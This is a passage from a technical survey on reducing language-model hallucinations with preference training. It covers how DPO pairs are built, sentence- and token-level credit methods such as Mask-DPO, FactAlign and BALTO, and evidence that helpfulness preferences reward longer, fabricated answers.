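where $s_i$ is the training signal for example $i$, either a target answer or a reward. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this guess whenever a new question was unfamiliar. They trained Llama-2-7B on multiple-choice questions whose answers were evenly spread over A to D, except that the unfamiliar ones always had B or C as the answer. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions drifted towards half B and half C. When the unfamiliar training questions had "I don't know" as their answer, the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions.

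The same happened with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, it learned to abstain, which is the better choice when a guess has less than a 60% chance of being right.

Unfamiliar text can also make the scores less accurate. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies by GPT-3.5 and another on biographies by Llama-2-7B, the model they were tuning, and used FActScore to label both sets. The reward model trained on GPT-3.5's biographies greatly overrated responses about unfamiliar people, probably because it had learned that unfamiliar details often earn high scores. Tuning with it produced biographies in which 53% of the facts were true, compared with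 64% for the other reward model and 47% for SFT alone.

Later work has refined this explanation without overturning it. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), accuracy on held-out facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts, but stayed level when the training data contained only known facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damages what a model knows about old ones, and that mixing old facts into the data only partly helps.

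Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, question whether the harm from fine-tuning on unknown facts depends on their overall share of the training data. They invented people with four attributes (birth year, death year, university and major) and taught a small Qwen model about some of them. They then fine-tuned the model on data in which every example of one attribute was unknown to it and the examples of the other attributes were known. Accuracy on the unknown attribute fell by more than half, even for people the model had already learned about. A small number of unknown facts did much more damage when the training set contained no known facts of the same kind. Learning the new facts also weakened the model's attention to the person's name in the question, and adding some known facts late in training largely restored it.

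If this applies to preference pairs, the riskiest chosen responses are those that include a kind of detail the model never knows, such as the death dates of minor officials. But these last three experiments trained models by imitation, and Gekhman and colleagues leave DPO to future work. The main evidence on DPO is still the pilot by Lin and colleagues.

### Natural errors and planted ones

Another way to build pairs is to start with a correct response and corrupt it. An editor, usually another language model, changes "cellist" to "flutist", and the altered text becomes the rejected response. If the original is correct, the label is almost certainly right, and the two texts have the same length and nearly the same wording. The DPO loss also concentrates on the change. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its words:

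$$h(y) = h(y_1) + h(y_2) + \dots + h(y_n)$$

where $h(y_t)$ is the log-ratio of the word at position $t$, computed from the probabilities that the model in training and the reference model give that word after the prompt and all earlier words. Up to the first altered word, the two sums are identical and cancel out.

The weakness is that the editor introduces the errors, and the model may rarely make them itself. If the model would call Ma a flutist in one biography out of a thousand, training it never to do so removes only that one error. A pair sampled from the model's own output is far more likely to contain a mistake it makes often, such as a wrong birth year that appears in 300 of the thousand biographies.

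The editor's habits can also reveal which response was edited. If the editor changes Ma's instrument to the flute but leaves a mention of his bow, the model can learn to reject such contradictions without learning anything about Ma. It might also learn that the less probable word is always wrong, which would make its popular misconceptions worse. If the editor rewrites whole sentences, the model may come to prefer the original author's style. One way to check for such shortcuts is to mask the names and train a classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses. If the classifier succeeds much more often than chance, the pairs probably contain a shortcut. Sampled pairs can fail this test too, for example because the chosen and rejected responses differ in length. If the correct originals come from an encyclopedia, they also bring back the problem of unfamiliar facts.

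Beam search, which keeps the several most probable word sequences, can produce near-identical pairs without planted errors. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) paired the top two summaries from beam search. An error here is a statement that the source document does not support. For comparison, the paper also paired the top summary with a greedy one, made by always taking the most probable next word, or with a random sample. The table shows AlignScore, an automatic measure of consistency, for BART, an older summarisation model that scored 61.9 before preference training.

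| Pair | Similarity of wording | Labels from two metrics | Beam search's top result always chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two from beam search | 94.0% | 86.6 | 62.0 |
| Beam search and greedy | 82.6% | 86.1 | 36.3 |
| Beam search and random sample | 34.9% | 72.0 | 66.4 |

The random samples were much less accurate than the beam-search summaries, so pairing the two gave the widest gap in factuality, but the model learned least from these pairs. Ye and colleagues think the two summaries were too easy to tell apart. Pairs of similar summaries worked much better, but only with good labels. Assuming that beam search's top result was the better one in these pairs improved the model little or not at all, and in one case made it much worse. This suggests that a wide score gap helps guard against wrong labels, but that a trainer should look for it between responses that are otherwise alike.

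### Keeping pairs on which metrics agree

When a wide score gap is not available, a second metric can make the label more reliable. Ye and colleagues scored each pair with two metrics that take little compute. One compares the meaning of the summary and source using sentence embeddings, and the other tests whether the source implies the summary. They dropped every pair on which the two metrics disagreed, 27% to 37% of the data.

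If two metrics each rank 80% of pairs correctly and err independently, they agree on 68% of pairs, and the shared label is right in 94% of those:

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.94$$

The gains were less consistent in practice. Compared with using both metrics and keeping the contradictory labels, the filter raised AlignScore in 11 of 16 cases and lowered it in 5, across four models, two datasets and two ways of forming pairs. The largest gain was 8.1 points and the largest loss was 1.9. For the two newer models, Llama-3.2 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the filter raised the score in every case, but by at most 1.7 points.

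These results are for one-sentence summaries, where the evidence is always available. Checking open-ended answers requires a search, and two verifiers that read the same search results will often make the same mistakes. A filter that keeps the labels they agree on would keep those wrong labels.

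## Giving credit to individual sentences and claims

However well a trainer picks the pairs, most chosen responses contain some false sentences and most rejected responses contain some true ones. DPO can't tell these sentences apart, because each response enters its loss as a single number. For a response of $n$ sentences, the log-ratio is a sum:

$$h(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} h(s_i), \qquad h(s_i) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}$$

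Here $s_{<i}$ stands for the sentences before $s_i$. A training step raises the probability of every sentence in the chosen response and lowers the probability of every sentence in the rejected one, all with the same weight. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output deserve the reward or the blame.

### The problem in one pair

Suppose the chosen biography of Yo-Yo Ma has three true sentences and one false one, and the rejected biography has one true sentence and three false ones.

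| Response | Sentence | True? | Push from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Ma was born in Paris. | Yes | Up |
| Chosen | He is a cellist. | Yes | Up |
| Chosen | He has recorded Bach's cello suites. | Yes | Up |
| Chosen | He made albums with the violinist Lang Lang. | No | Up (wrong) |
| Rejected | Ma was born in 1951. | No | Down |
| Rejected | He is a flutist. | No | Down |
| Rejected | He grew up in Vienna. | No | Down |
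| Rejected | He has performed at the Sydney Opera House. | Yes | Down (wrong) |

The two wrong updates can lower the loss on their own. With $\beta = 0.1$, raising the log-ratio of the Lang Lang sentence to +2 and lowering that of the Sydney sentence to −2 gives a margin of 0.4. This reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.51, even though the model has only become less accurate.

Some of the wrong pushes average out over many pairs. A true sentence that turns up three times as often in chosen responses as in rejected ones gets a net push in the right direction. Averaging doesn't help with errors that the model nearly always makes. If 29 of 30 sampled biographies give 1951 as Ma's birth year, the chosen and rejected responses will usually both contain this error, and the two pushes roughly cancel.

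False material can also be a tiny part of a response. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3-8B's answers to questions about financial documents. On average, errors made up 2.8% of an answer's tokens (words or pieces of words), but 94.7% of groups of eight answers to the same question included at least one answer with an error. If training penalizes an entire answer for such an error, almost all of the penalized text is correct.

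### Masking the misleading sentences

The most direct remedy is to remove from the loss the terms that push the model in the wrong direction. In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a trained annotator model, ANAH-v2, to label every sentence as "no facts", "no hallucination", "contradictory" or "unverifiable", and counted the last two as hallucinations. They scored each response by its share of sentences without hallucinations, then paired the highest-scoring response to each question with the lowest-scoring one.

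Let $a_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is a hallucination and 0 if it is not. The masked sums for the chosen and rejected responses are

$$M_w = \sum_{s_i \in y_w} (1 - a_i)\, h(s_i), \qquad M_l = \sum_{s_j \in y_l} a_j\, h(s_j)$$

and the loss has the same form as before:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta M_w - \beta M_l\big)$$

In the example, the masks remove the sentences about Lang Lang and the Sydney Opera House. Training then raises the probability of three true sentences and lowers the probability of three false ones. Shifting the probabilities of only the two masked sentences, as above, now leaves the loss at 0.69. Masking also helps with the shared birth year, because 1951 drops out of the chosen response's sum but stays in the rejected one's, so the net effect is to make the model less likely to generate it.

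Gu and colleagues trained on 8,046 questions about 2,682 topics and tested on 177 questions about other topics from the same collection. The sentence counts are totals over the test set.

| Model | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct (ANAH-v2) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 461 | 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| Plain DPO | 447 | 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

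Masking adds nine points to plain DPO according to ANAH-v2 but only two according to FActScore. ANAH-v2 also labelled the training pairs, and Gu and colleagues concede that this makes their results "somewhat exaggerated". Compared with the untrained model, Mask-DPO cut false sentences by 66% by ANAH-v2's count, but cut unsupported claims per answer by only 13% by FActScore's (from 21.3 to 18.6). The FActScore figures are the safer guide, and they show a real but modest advantage for masking. Gu and colleagues also report a gain on biographies, which the training questions did not include.

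Masking doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar facts. When Gu and colleagues gave the model a reference document to use when writing the chosen responses, the trained model's share of correct sentences fell to 39.4%, below the untrained model's, and its false sentences rose from 476 to 1,347. The masks had removed every sentence that ANAH-v2 labeled false. The remaining sentences were true, but the model could not have written them from memory, and the same kind of text made the models less factual in the pilot study by Lin and colleagues.

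### Sentence labels without pairs

DPO needs two responses to compare, but a sentence in one biography often has no counterpart in another. KTO needs only a good or bad label, so it extends easily to sentences. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) treats each sentence as a response to a prompt made up of the original question and the sentences before it.

With all class weights set to one, the KTO loss on a text with log-ratio $h$ is

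$$\ell(h) = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta (h - z_0)\big) & \text{if the text is good} \\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta (z_0 - h)\big) & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

where $z_0$ is the reference point. FactAlign applies this loss twice, to the whole response and to each of its $n$ sentences:

$$\mathcal{L} = \ell\big(h(y)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(s_i)\big)$$

In the published version, a response is good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, a cut-off that split the samples about evenly. A sentence is good only if the evidence supports all its claims. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and checks them against Wikipedia passages. Huang and Chen set $\lambda$ to 2. They use a $\beta$ of 0.1 for responses and 0.5 for sentences, because a sentence has a smaller log-ratio than a whole response.

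The two terms can pull in opposite directions. Take a false sentence in a good response of four sentences. At the start of training, when $z_0$ and all log-ratios are zero, the response term pushes the sentence up with a weight of $0.1/4 = 0.025$. The sentence term pushes it down with a weight of

$$\frac{2}{4} \times \frac{0.5}{4} = 0.0625$$

so the net push is down, as it should be. But the sentence term is an average, so its push on any one sentence shrinks as the response grows. At ten sentences, the two pushes are equal, and in longer responses the false sentence starts out being reinforced. Many of FactAlign's training responses were probably longer than that, since the starting model's answers on LongFact averaged 67 claims. The response term's push fades as its log-ratio moves away from the reference point, which should shift the balance back later in training.

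Huang and Chen trained the model in three rounds. In each round they wrote new prompts, sampled responses from the current model, labelled them and added them to the training data. They also mixed in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The ablations below start from Gemma-2B after supervised fine-tuning and remove one component at a time.

| Training | F1@100 on LongFact | Precision |
|---|---|---|
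| SFT only | 61.7 | 77.4 |
| FactAlign, three rounds | 86.5 | 79.6 |
| FactAlign, one round | 77.1 | 78.4 |
| One round, no sentence term | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| One round, no general data | 61.3 | 65.7 |
| One round, no factuality data | 68.9 | 69.9 |

The sentence term adds 4.0 points of F1@100 and 5.2 points of precision. Without it, one round of training made the model less precise than it was after SFT, so the sentence labels kept the model from losing accuracy as it gained coverage. However, moving the response cut-off from 0.75 to 0.65 or 0.85 lowers F1@100 by about 3 points, nearly as much as dropping the sentence term, and the sentence loss sometimes made training unstable. Huang and Chen suspect there was too little factuality data relative to the general data.

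Removing the general data did far more damage. The model overfitted, often repeated itself, and ended with lower precision than after SFT. Additional rounds raised F1@100 by another 9.4 points but precision by only 1.2, so they mostly taught the model to say more. Over all of training, the number of claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, and unsupported claims rose from about 15 to about 28. Llama-3-8B, which already wrote long answers, improved in a more useful way, with F1@100 rising from 80.0 to 87.3 and unsupported claims falling from about 34 to 29 per answer. These are the developers' own figures, and Amatya and colleagues had little success when they rebuilt FactAlign and other methods.

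### Steps of a reasoning trace

With reasoning models, the trainer has to decide which steps in the chain of thought to reinforce, because a model may reach the right answer and then abandon it. *MR-Align* does this with a version of KTO that weights each step by the type of reasoning it contains.

The training examples come from short factual questions that Qwen3-8B answered both with and without reasoning. A reasoning trace counts as good if only the answer with reasoning was right, and bad if only the answer without it was right. This gave 4,830 good traces and 2,143 bad ones. Language models then labelled each segment of a trace with one or two of 15 types of move, such as retrieval, decomposition, backtracking or self-verification.

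The weight of a segment depends on how typical its transition is. If segment $t$ makes move $c_t$ after move $c_{t-1}$, its weight is

$$w_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{P^{\pm}(c_t \mid c_{t-1})}{P(c_t \mid c_{t-1})},\ \frac{1}{e},\ e\right)$$

$P$ is the frequency of the transition across all traces, and $P^{\pm}$ is its frequency among good traces if the trace is good, or among bad traces if it is bad. The clip keeps the weight between 0.37 and 2.72. Suppose that 20% of retrieval steps in good traces are followed by self-verification, compared with 8% in bad traces and 16% overall. The step to self-verification then has a weight of 1.25 in a good trace and 0.5 in a bad one, so training reinforces it strongly in good traces and discourages it only weakly in bad ones. The final answer always has a weight of one.

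These weights don't measure whether a claim is true. A retrieval step that recalls the wrong birth year gets the same weight as one that recalls the right year if the surrounding moves are the same. The method can therefore make a model use its knowledge more consistently, but it cannot correct a false belief. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the NQ-Open question set rose from 34.1% to 37.3%, compared with 35.5% for ordinary KTO on the same traces. Consistent with this limit, the gains were largest on questions where the untrained model's reasoning and answer disagreed, and there was little change where both were wrong.

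The evidence on long answers is mixed. *MR-Align* raised Qwen3-8B's F1@K on LongFact from 81.1 to 83.3. Simple imitation of the training examples reached 85.0, but with 13 claims per answer instead of 19. *MR-Align* scored 0.5 points higher than imitation on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 points higher on a distilled DeepSeek model.

### Sentence and token credit in reinforcement learning

Several methods from 2026 use reinforcement learning instead of DPO to assign credit within a response. They build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each an advantage, its reward relative to the group's average. Every token of an answer normally gets that answer's advantage, so GRPO has the same problem as DPO. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on models that answer from retrieved passages. Among the sentences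 whose probability GRPO would change, it raised the probability for 75.5% of those that the model had written itself and that the passages supported, but also for 72.0% of the sentences copied from the passages and 58.8% of the sentences too empty to need evidence.

Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, gives a sentence credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. The method then computes each sentence's advantage by comparing it with all the sentences in the group. One ablation on Qwen3.5-9B keeps these credits but uses a single advantage for each answer. The share of self-written sentences without support rose from 2.9% to 4.0% on average across five test sets, and it rose on four of the five. However, this model also wrote slightly more supported sentences (3.3 per answer instead of 3.0). The ablation is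 one of the cleaner tests of the idea because a judge model that was not used in training measured the errors.

BALTO goes down to the token. An evaluator checks each claim against a reference document and, if the claim is false, marks only the tokens responsible. In a claim that revenue fell by 11.4% in 2024, it might mark just the "11.4%". With $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the advantages are

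$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for a wrong token} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{for a token in a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{for any other token} \end{cases}$$

In an answer with 4 wrong tokens and 40 supported ones, each supported token gets a reward of +0.1, so the rewards and penalties cancel. This is meant to shift probability from false to true content without discouraging the answer as a whole. An answer with no errors receives no reward or penalty, which removes the incentive to pad it with safe claims.

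On the financial questions, BALTO raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers without any error from 34.6% to 92.5%. GRPO with a reward for the share of correct claims reached 91.7%, but only 51.1% of its answers kept enough information, compared with 57.9% for BALTO. Giving credit to individual tokens thus helped mainly by preserving content. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, BALTO did not preserve enough, and Li and colleagues' combined score, which multiplies the two shares, fell from 57.1 for the untrained model to 37.3.

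### Sentences that depend on earlier ones

Methods that split a response into units judge each one separately, even though later sentences build on earlier ones. If a rejected biography says that Ma is a flutist and then that his flute is made of gold, Mask-DPO penalises both sentences equally. The second penalty is mostly unnecessary, because the model would be unlikely to mention a gold flute if it hadn't first called Ma a flutist. Luo and colleagues describe a similar problem in reasoning models, where an unreliable step can affect the final answer.

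Masking a sentence removes it from the loss, but the model still reads it, which partly answers the objection. Each $h(s_i)$ is still conditional on everything before it. *EAVer* (2026) uses the same method to train a fact-checking model. The chosen and rejected texts contain identical claims, searches and evidence, and the DPO score counts only the words "supported" and "unsupported". The model can read all the evidence, but training cannot reward accidental changes in how it searches.

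This keeps the context but doesn't penalize the mistake that started the chain more than the later ones. Training on pairs of responses that share an opening does. *HII-DPO* (2026), a method for models that describe images, selects pairs that are identical up to a sentence where one response stays accurate and the other mentions an object that isn't in the picture. DPO then compares two continuations of the same text. But long responses sampled independently rarely share an opening, so a trainer would have to sample several continuations from chosen points. The ablations of Mask-DPO and FactAlign don't test how much dependence between sentences matters.

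### Sentences with both true and false claims

Many sentences mix true and false claims, and a single label is still too coarse for them. FactAlign marks all such sentences as bad, so it penalises the true birthplace in "Ma was born in Paris in 1951" along with the false year. Gu and colleagues expect labels for clauses or phrases to work better, but say there is a lack of annotators capable of producing them.

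The ablations of BALTO on the financial questions support smaller units. All the rows are for Qwen3-8B.

| Setting | Answers without errors | Answers with enough information | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| Penalty on the whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6 |
| No reward for supported claims | 78.2% | 36.1% | 28.2 |
| 20% of wrong tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% | 48.7 |
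| 20% of supported tokens marked wrong | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

Penalising the whole claim made answers less accurate and less informative. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because a longer penalised span also increases $N^-$, which raises the reward for supported tokens. Structured output avoids having to locate errors in running text. Liu and Wang's model lists its claims separately, so they can apply the factuality reward only to the claims' tokens.

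### Noisy labels

Averaging claim labels into a response's score partly cancels their errors. A sentence-level loss uses each label directly, so a poor verifier may harm it more. This is mostly not a problem for Mask-DPO, because masking only removes terms from the DPO loss. For a given pair, a wrong label can never push a sentence in a direction that plain DPO would not.

The effect is easy to calculate for the Ma example, where 25% of DPO's pushes are wrong. If the annotator mislabels a share $e$ of sentences at random, the expected share of wrong pushes that survive the masks is about

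$$\frac{0.25\,e}{0.75\,(1-e) + 0.25\,e}$$

This is 3.6% for an error rate of 10% and 7.7% for an error rate of 20%. It reaches 25% only when the labels are no better than a coin toss. Masking with bad labels also discards good training signal, but that is a milder fault than reinforcing a falsehood. (The labels also decide which responses form a pair, a risk that plain DPO shares.)

Methods are more vulnerable to labelling errors when the label decides whether a statement is made more or less likely. FactAlign's sentence term and BALTO both make a true statement less likely if it is labelled false, even in an excellent response. In the table above, marking 20% of supported tokens as wrong lowered BALTO's combined score by 20 points, while missing 20% of the wrong tokens lowered it by 5. Li and colleagues conclude that marking supported tokens as wrong does more harm than missing errors. But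 the test exaggerates the difference, because the first condition adds far more incorrect labels. In an answer with 8 wrong tokens and 150 supported ones, missing 20% of the wrong tokens loses one or two labels, while marking 20% of the supported tokens as wrong adds 30 false labels to the 8 correct ones. When people checked the claims that the evaluator had actually labelled as hallucinations, they confirmed 81% of them.

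Fine-grained labels may also reduce accuracy when they come from an unsuitable source. Gu and colleagues tested SePO, which uses a separate model to estimate a reward for each token, and found that only 58.5% of the sentences it produced on their test set were correct, ten points below plain DPO. They suggest this happened because its reward model had not been trained for the task. One compromise is to use a more reliable coarse label to limit the effect of the fine ones. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) does this for reasoning tasks by distributing the reward for a whole step over its tokens according to their estimated influence. The step's reward serves as a baseline, so a few badly scored tokens can't dominate the update.

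*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that F-DPO, which uses a single true-or-false label per response, lowered hallucination rates in seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Training can therefore reduce hallucinations without giving credit to individual sentences or claims, and the case for doing so depends on how much more it helps than whole-response training.

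### Less text to learn from

Masking removes a quarter of the sentences in the Ma example, and would remove half if both responses were half true. Plain DPO pushes the removed sentences the wrong way, so there is little reason to keep them. Mask-DPO did better than plain DPO with less text in its loss.

Masking also makes training update the remaining sentences more strongly. If every sentence in the example has moved by 1 in the direction that DPO favours, the margin is 0.8 under DPO but 0.6 under Mask-DPO, which counts only six sentences. The smaller margin gives the pair a weight of 0.35 instead of 0.31. Some of the advantage of masking could therefore come from the stronger update. Running plain DPO with a range of values for $\beta$ would show how much, but Gu and colleagues don't report such a test.

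Which text remains in the training signal matters more. A model that learns only what to avoid can lower its loss by saying less. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for supported claims and trained on the errors alone, both accuracy and informativeness fell sharply.

### Sentences that say nothing

Sentence labels encourage a model to write sentences without facts when they count those sentences as correct. ANAH-v2 has a separate label for such sentences, but Mask-DPO treats them as correct. It therefore keeps them in the chosen response's sum and drops them from the rejected one's, so training can raise their probability but never lower it. Plain DPO raises their probability in chosen responses and lowers it in rejected ones.

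The published counts suggest that this matters. After Mask-DPO training, the number of correct sentences rose by 19%, but the number of supported claims per answer, as measured by FActScore, did not increase (5.95 before, 5.90 after). In Gu and colleagues' sample answer about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, the trained model's answer repeatedly refers to Māori cultural heritage and ends with the hope that the explanation helps. It omits the untrained model's correct statement that the pendants are made of greenstone.

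Pham and colleagues tried to discourage empty sentences by giving them no credit. When they removed this rule, the share of empty sentences rose from 13% to 19%. On ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, the error rate of sentences the model wrote itself rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. When they rewarded only sentence support, with neither this rule nor one against copying, the model copied more from the passages than it had before training. Mask-DPO could adopt a similar rule without extra work by leaving sentences labelled "no facts" out of both sums.

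## Why helpfulness preferences reward fabrication, and how factuality pairs are mixed in

A chat model has to write stories and fix code as well as state facts. Developers therefore also train it on helpfulness preference data, which ranks pairs of responses by how much people or a judge model like them overall. Some researchers argue that this data teaches models to fabricate. The argument has three premises:

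1. Judges prefer longer, more detailed and more confident responses.
2. Judges rarely check claims.
3. A model that is short of knowledge can supply detail only by inventing it.

If all three are true, a detailed falsehood will often beat a short, honest answer, and preference training will make such falsehoods more common.

Much depends on how often judges notice errors. Suppose that each claim adds 1 point to a response's rating, and that each error the judge notices subtracts 5. If the judge notices a share $d$ of all errors, a claim with probability $p$ of being true changes the expected rating by

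$$1 - 5d(1-p)$$

If the judge notices every error, a claim raises the expected rating only if it has more than an 80% chance of being true. If the judge notices half of the errors, the threshold drops to 60%. If the judge notices only a tenth, even a claim that is certainly false raises the expected rating by half a point. The point values are invented, but any judge who likes detail and overlooks enough errors will reward guessing.

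### Longer and more confident answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with RLHF on three preference datasets. All three datasets favoured longer answers, and the models trained on them wrote longer answers too.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Human raters | Upvotes | Generated automatically |
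| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Tokens per answer, before and after | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To get the last row, they sorted the answers into bands of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain disappeared. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting models to the SFT models 56%, 59% and 64% of the time, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained on the ordinary reward. But length can't be all that the annotators liked, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than training on the length formula did, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons.

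These results are stronger evidence about reward models than about people. On WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets labelled by hired raters, the raters preferred the longer answer just 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the model had learned little from most pairs, and that its confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer even when that was the wrong choice.

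A later study, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), gives similar evidence. It compared human preferences with those of four reward models and of language models acting as judges. The reward models disagreed with people most about vagueness and jargon, and the judge models about length and vagueness. Human votes may have similar weaknesses. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's public arena for comparing chatbots, warns that longer and more confident answers may win votes and that some users may not read both answers carefully, but it does not measure either effect.

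The evidence on confidence comes mainly from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers rated responses for overall quality, and another rated how assertive the same responses were. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.68. Good answers may also sound more assured, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that people reward assertiveness. The researchers also used hidden instructions to vary the models' tone. Responses written to sound authoritative got slightly higher quality ratings, and cautious ones got the lowest. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

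### Errors that judges overlook

In an earlier experiment in the same study, crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and a separate group rated the texts for overall quality. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A model trained on such ratings would learn that a wrong answer lowers the rating less than a refusal does.

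Hidden errors alone don't explain the small penalty, because the analysis counted only the errors that crowdworkers had found. But when the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, they found that crowdworkers had underestimated the rate of factual errors, especially in assertive responses. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer.

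Raters seem to find it hard to judge truth separately from quality. When the researchers swapped in an answer to a different question, crowdworkers marked it as less factual, although an answer's truth doesn't depend on the question. The study used news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so raters might take more care over a biography or a medical answer. Factual errors did lower the ratings, so it is a little too strong to say that raters rarely check.

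An automated judge may not even be told to check facts. Lin and colleagues built their helpfulness data with a judge prompt that awards a response up to five points for relevance, coverage of the question, usefulness, a clear and comprehensive answer, and an expert and engaging one. No point depends on whether the claims are true. The prompt includes an instruction to use "web search knowledge as necessary", but the judge is a fine-tuned Llama-2 with no search engine.

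### Where the extra detail comes from

The premise that models can supply detail only by inventing it is the weakest of the three. Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B on helpfulness pairs and counted the claims in its answers before and after training. They tested it on biographies, 241 factual questions from a general benchmark (Alpaca Fact), and 141 knowledge-intensive prompts from several sources (FAVA).

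| | Correct and incorrect, SFT | Correct and incorrect, after helpfulness DPO | Correct share of the net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 21.1, 26.8 | 24.6, 35.0 | 30% |
| Alpaca Fact | 16.7, 29.0 | 22.9, 34.6 | 53% |
| FAVA | 21.2, 25.8 | 28.1, 26.8 | 87% |

The results on biographies support the argument. Errors rose from 26.8 to 35.0 per response, an increase more than twice as large as that in correct claims, and FActScore fell from 44.7 to 42.3. On Alpaca Fact, however, the added material was more accurate than what the model wrote before, and FActScore rose from 38.6 to 41.6. On FAVA, nearly all the net increase in claims was correct, but FActScore still fell from 54.4 to 52.9 because it averages the precision of each response instead of pooling the claims. The model had therefore been leaving out correct claims that it could have made.

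The difference probably lies in how much the model knows about the subject. The biography test deliberately includes obscure people. For the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the model trained for helpfulness wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the SFT model wrote a fairly short one. For the well-known actor Ji Sung, all the models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies.

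A well-informed model can write longer answers without losing much precision. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that precision on biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words were correct.

A model can also fill space without inventing facts, by repeating itself, adding filler claims or staying vague, and the automated judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favored vague answers more than people did. The argument that helpfulness preferences reward fabrication is therefore strongest when obscure subjects call for specific facts and a judge model supplies the labels. Llama-2-Chat, which Meta trained on its own preference data, fits the pattern. It won 66.2% of comparisons with Lin and colleagues' helpfulness-trained model,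 but its biographies averaged 43.6 errors and had a FActScore of 33.2. Its training differed in many other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

### The parts of FLAME

Lin and colleagues designed FLAME to keep the benefits of helpfulness training without the fabrication. It changes both stages of their standard pipeline, SFT and DPO. The standard pipeline starts with SFT on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. The SFT model then writes four responses to each of about 20,000 new instructions and scores them from 1 to 5 with the judge prompt described above. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each instruction become a helpfulness pair, which gives 18,454 pairs for DPO.

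It first separates instructions that call for facts from those that don't by asking the SFT model, yes or no, whether each one needs "factual knowledge from Wikipedia". A request for a brief history of coffee counts as fact-based, and a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. The model classified 1,013 of the 3,200 SFT instructions as fact-based. Some of its decisions are odd, such as a yes for a request to solve a cubic equation, where Wikipedia would be of little use for checking the algebra.

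In the SFT stage, FLAME keeps the human-written answers for stories, advice and opinions. For fact-based instructions, it replaces each human answer with ten answers from the pretrained model, which is prompted with five similar instructions and their human answers as examples. This is meant to avoid teaching the model to state facts it hasn't learned, a danger Lin and colleagues had seen in their pilot study.

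For the DPO stage, FLAME adds a second reward model that scores the factuality of responses to fact-based instructions. The helpfulness model still rates each response from 1 to 5, and the factuality model measures the response's precision against ten Wikipedia passages. The same four responses to a fact-based instruction can therefore supply both a helpfulness pair and a factuality pair.

These two pairs can conflict. If the most accurate response is also the least helpful, the factuality pair raises its probability and the helpfulness pair lowers it, so their effects on that response cancel at the start of training. FLAME's 0.5-point limit on the difference in helpfulness ratings reduces such conflicts, but it also drops pairs in which the more accurate response is much more helpful, even though those pairs cause no conflict.

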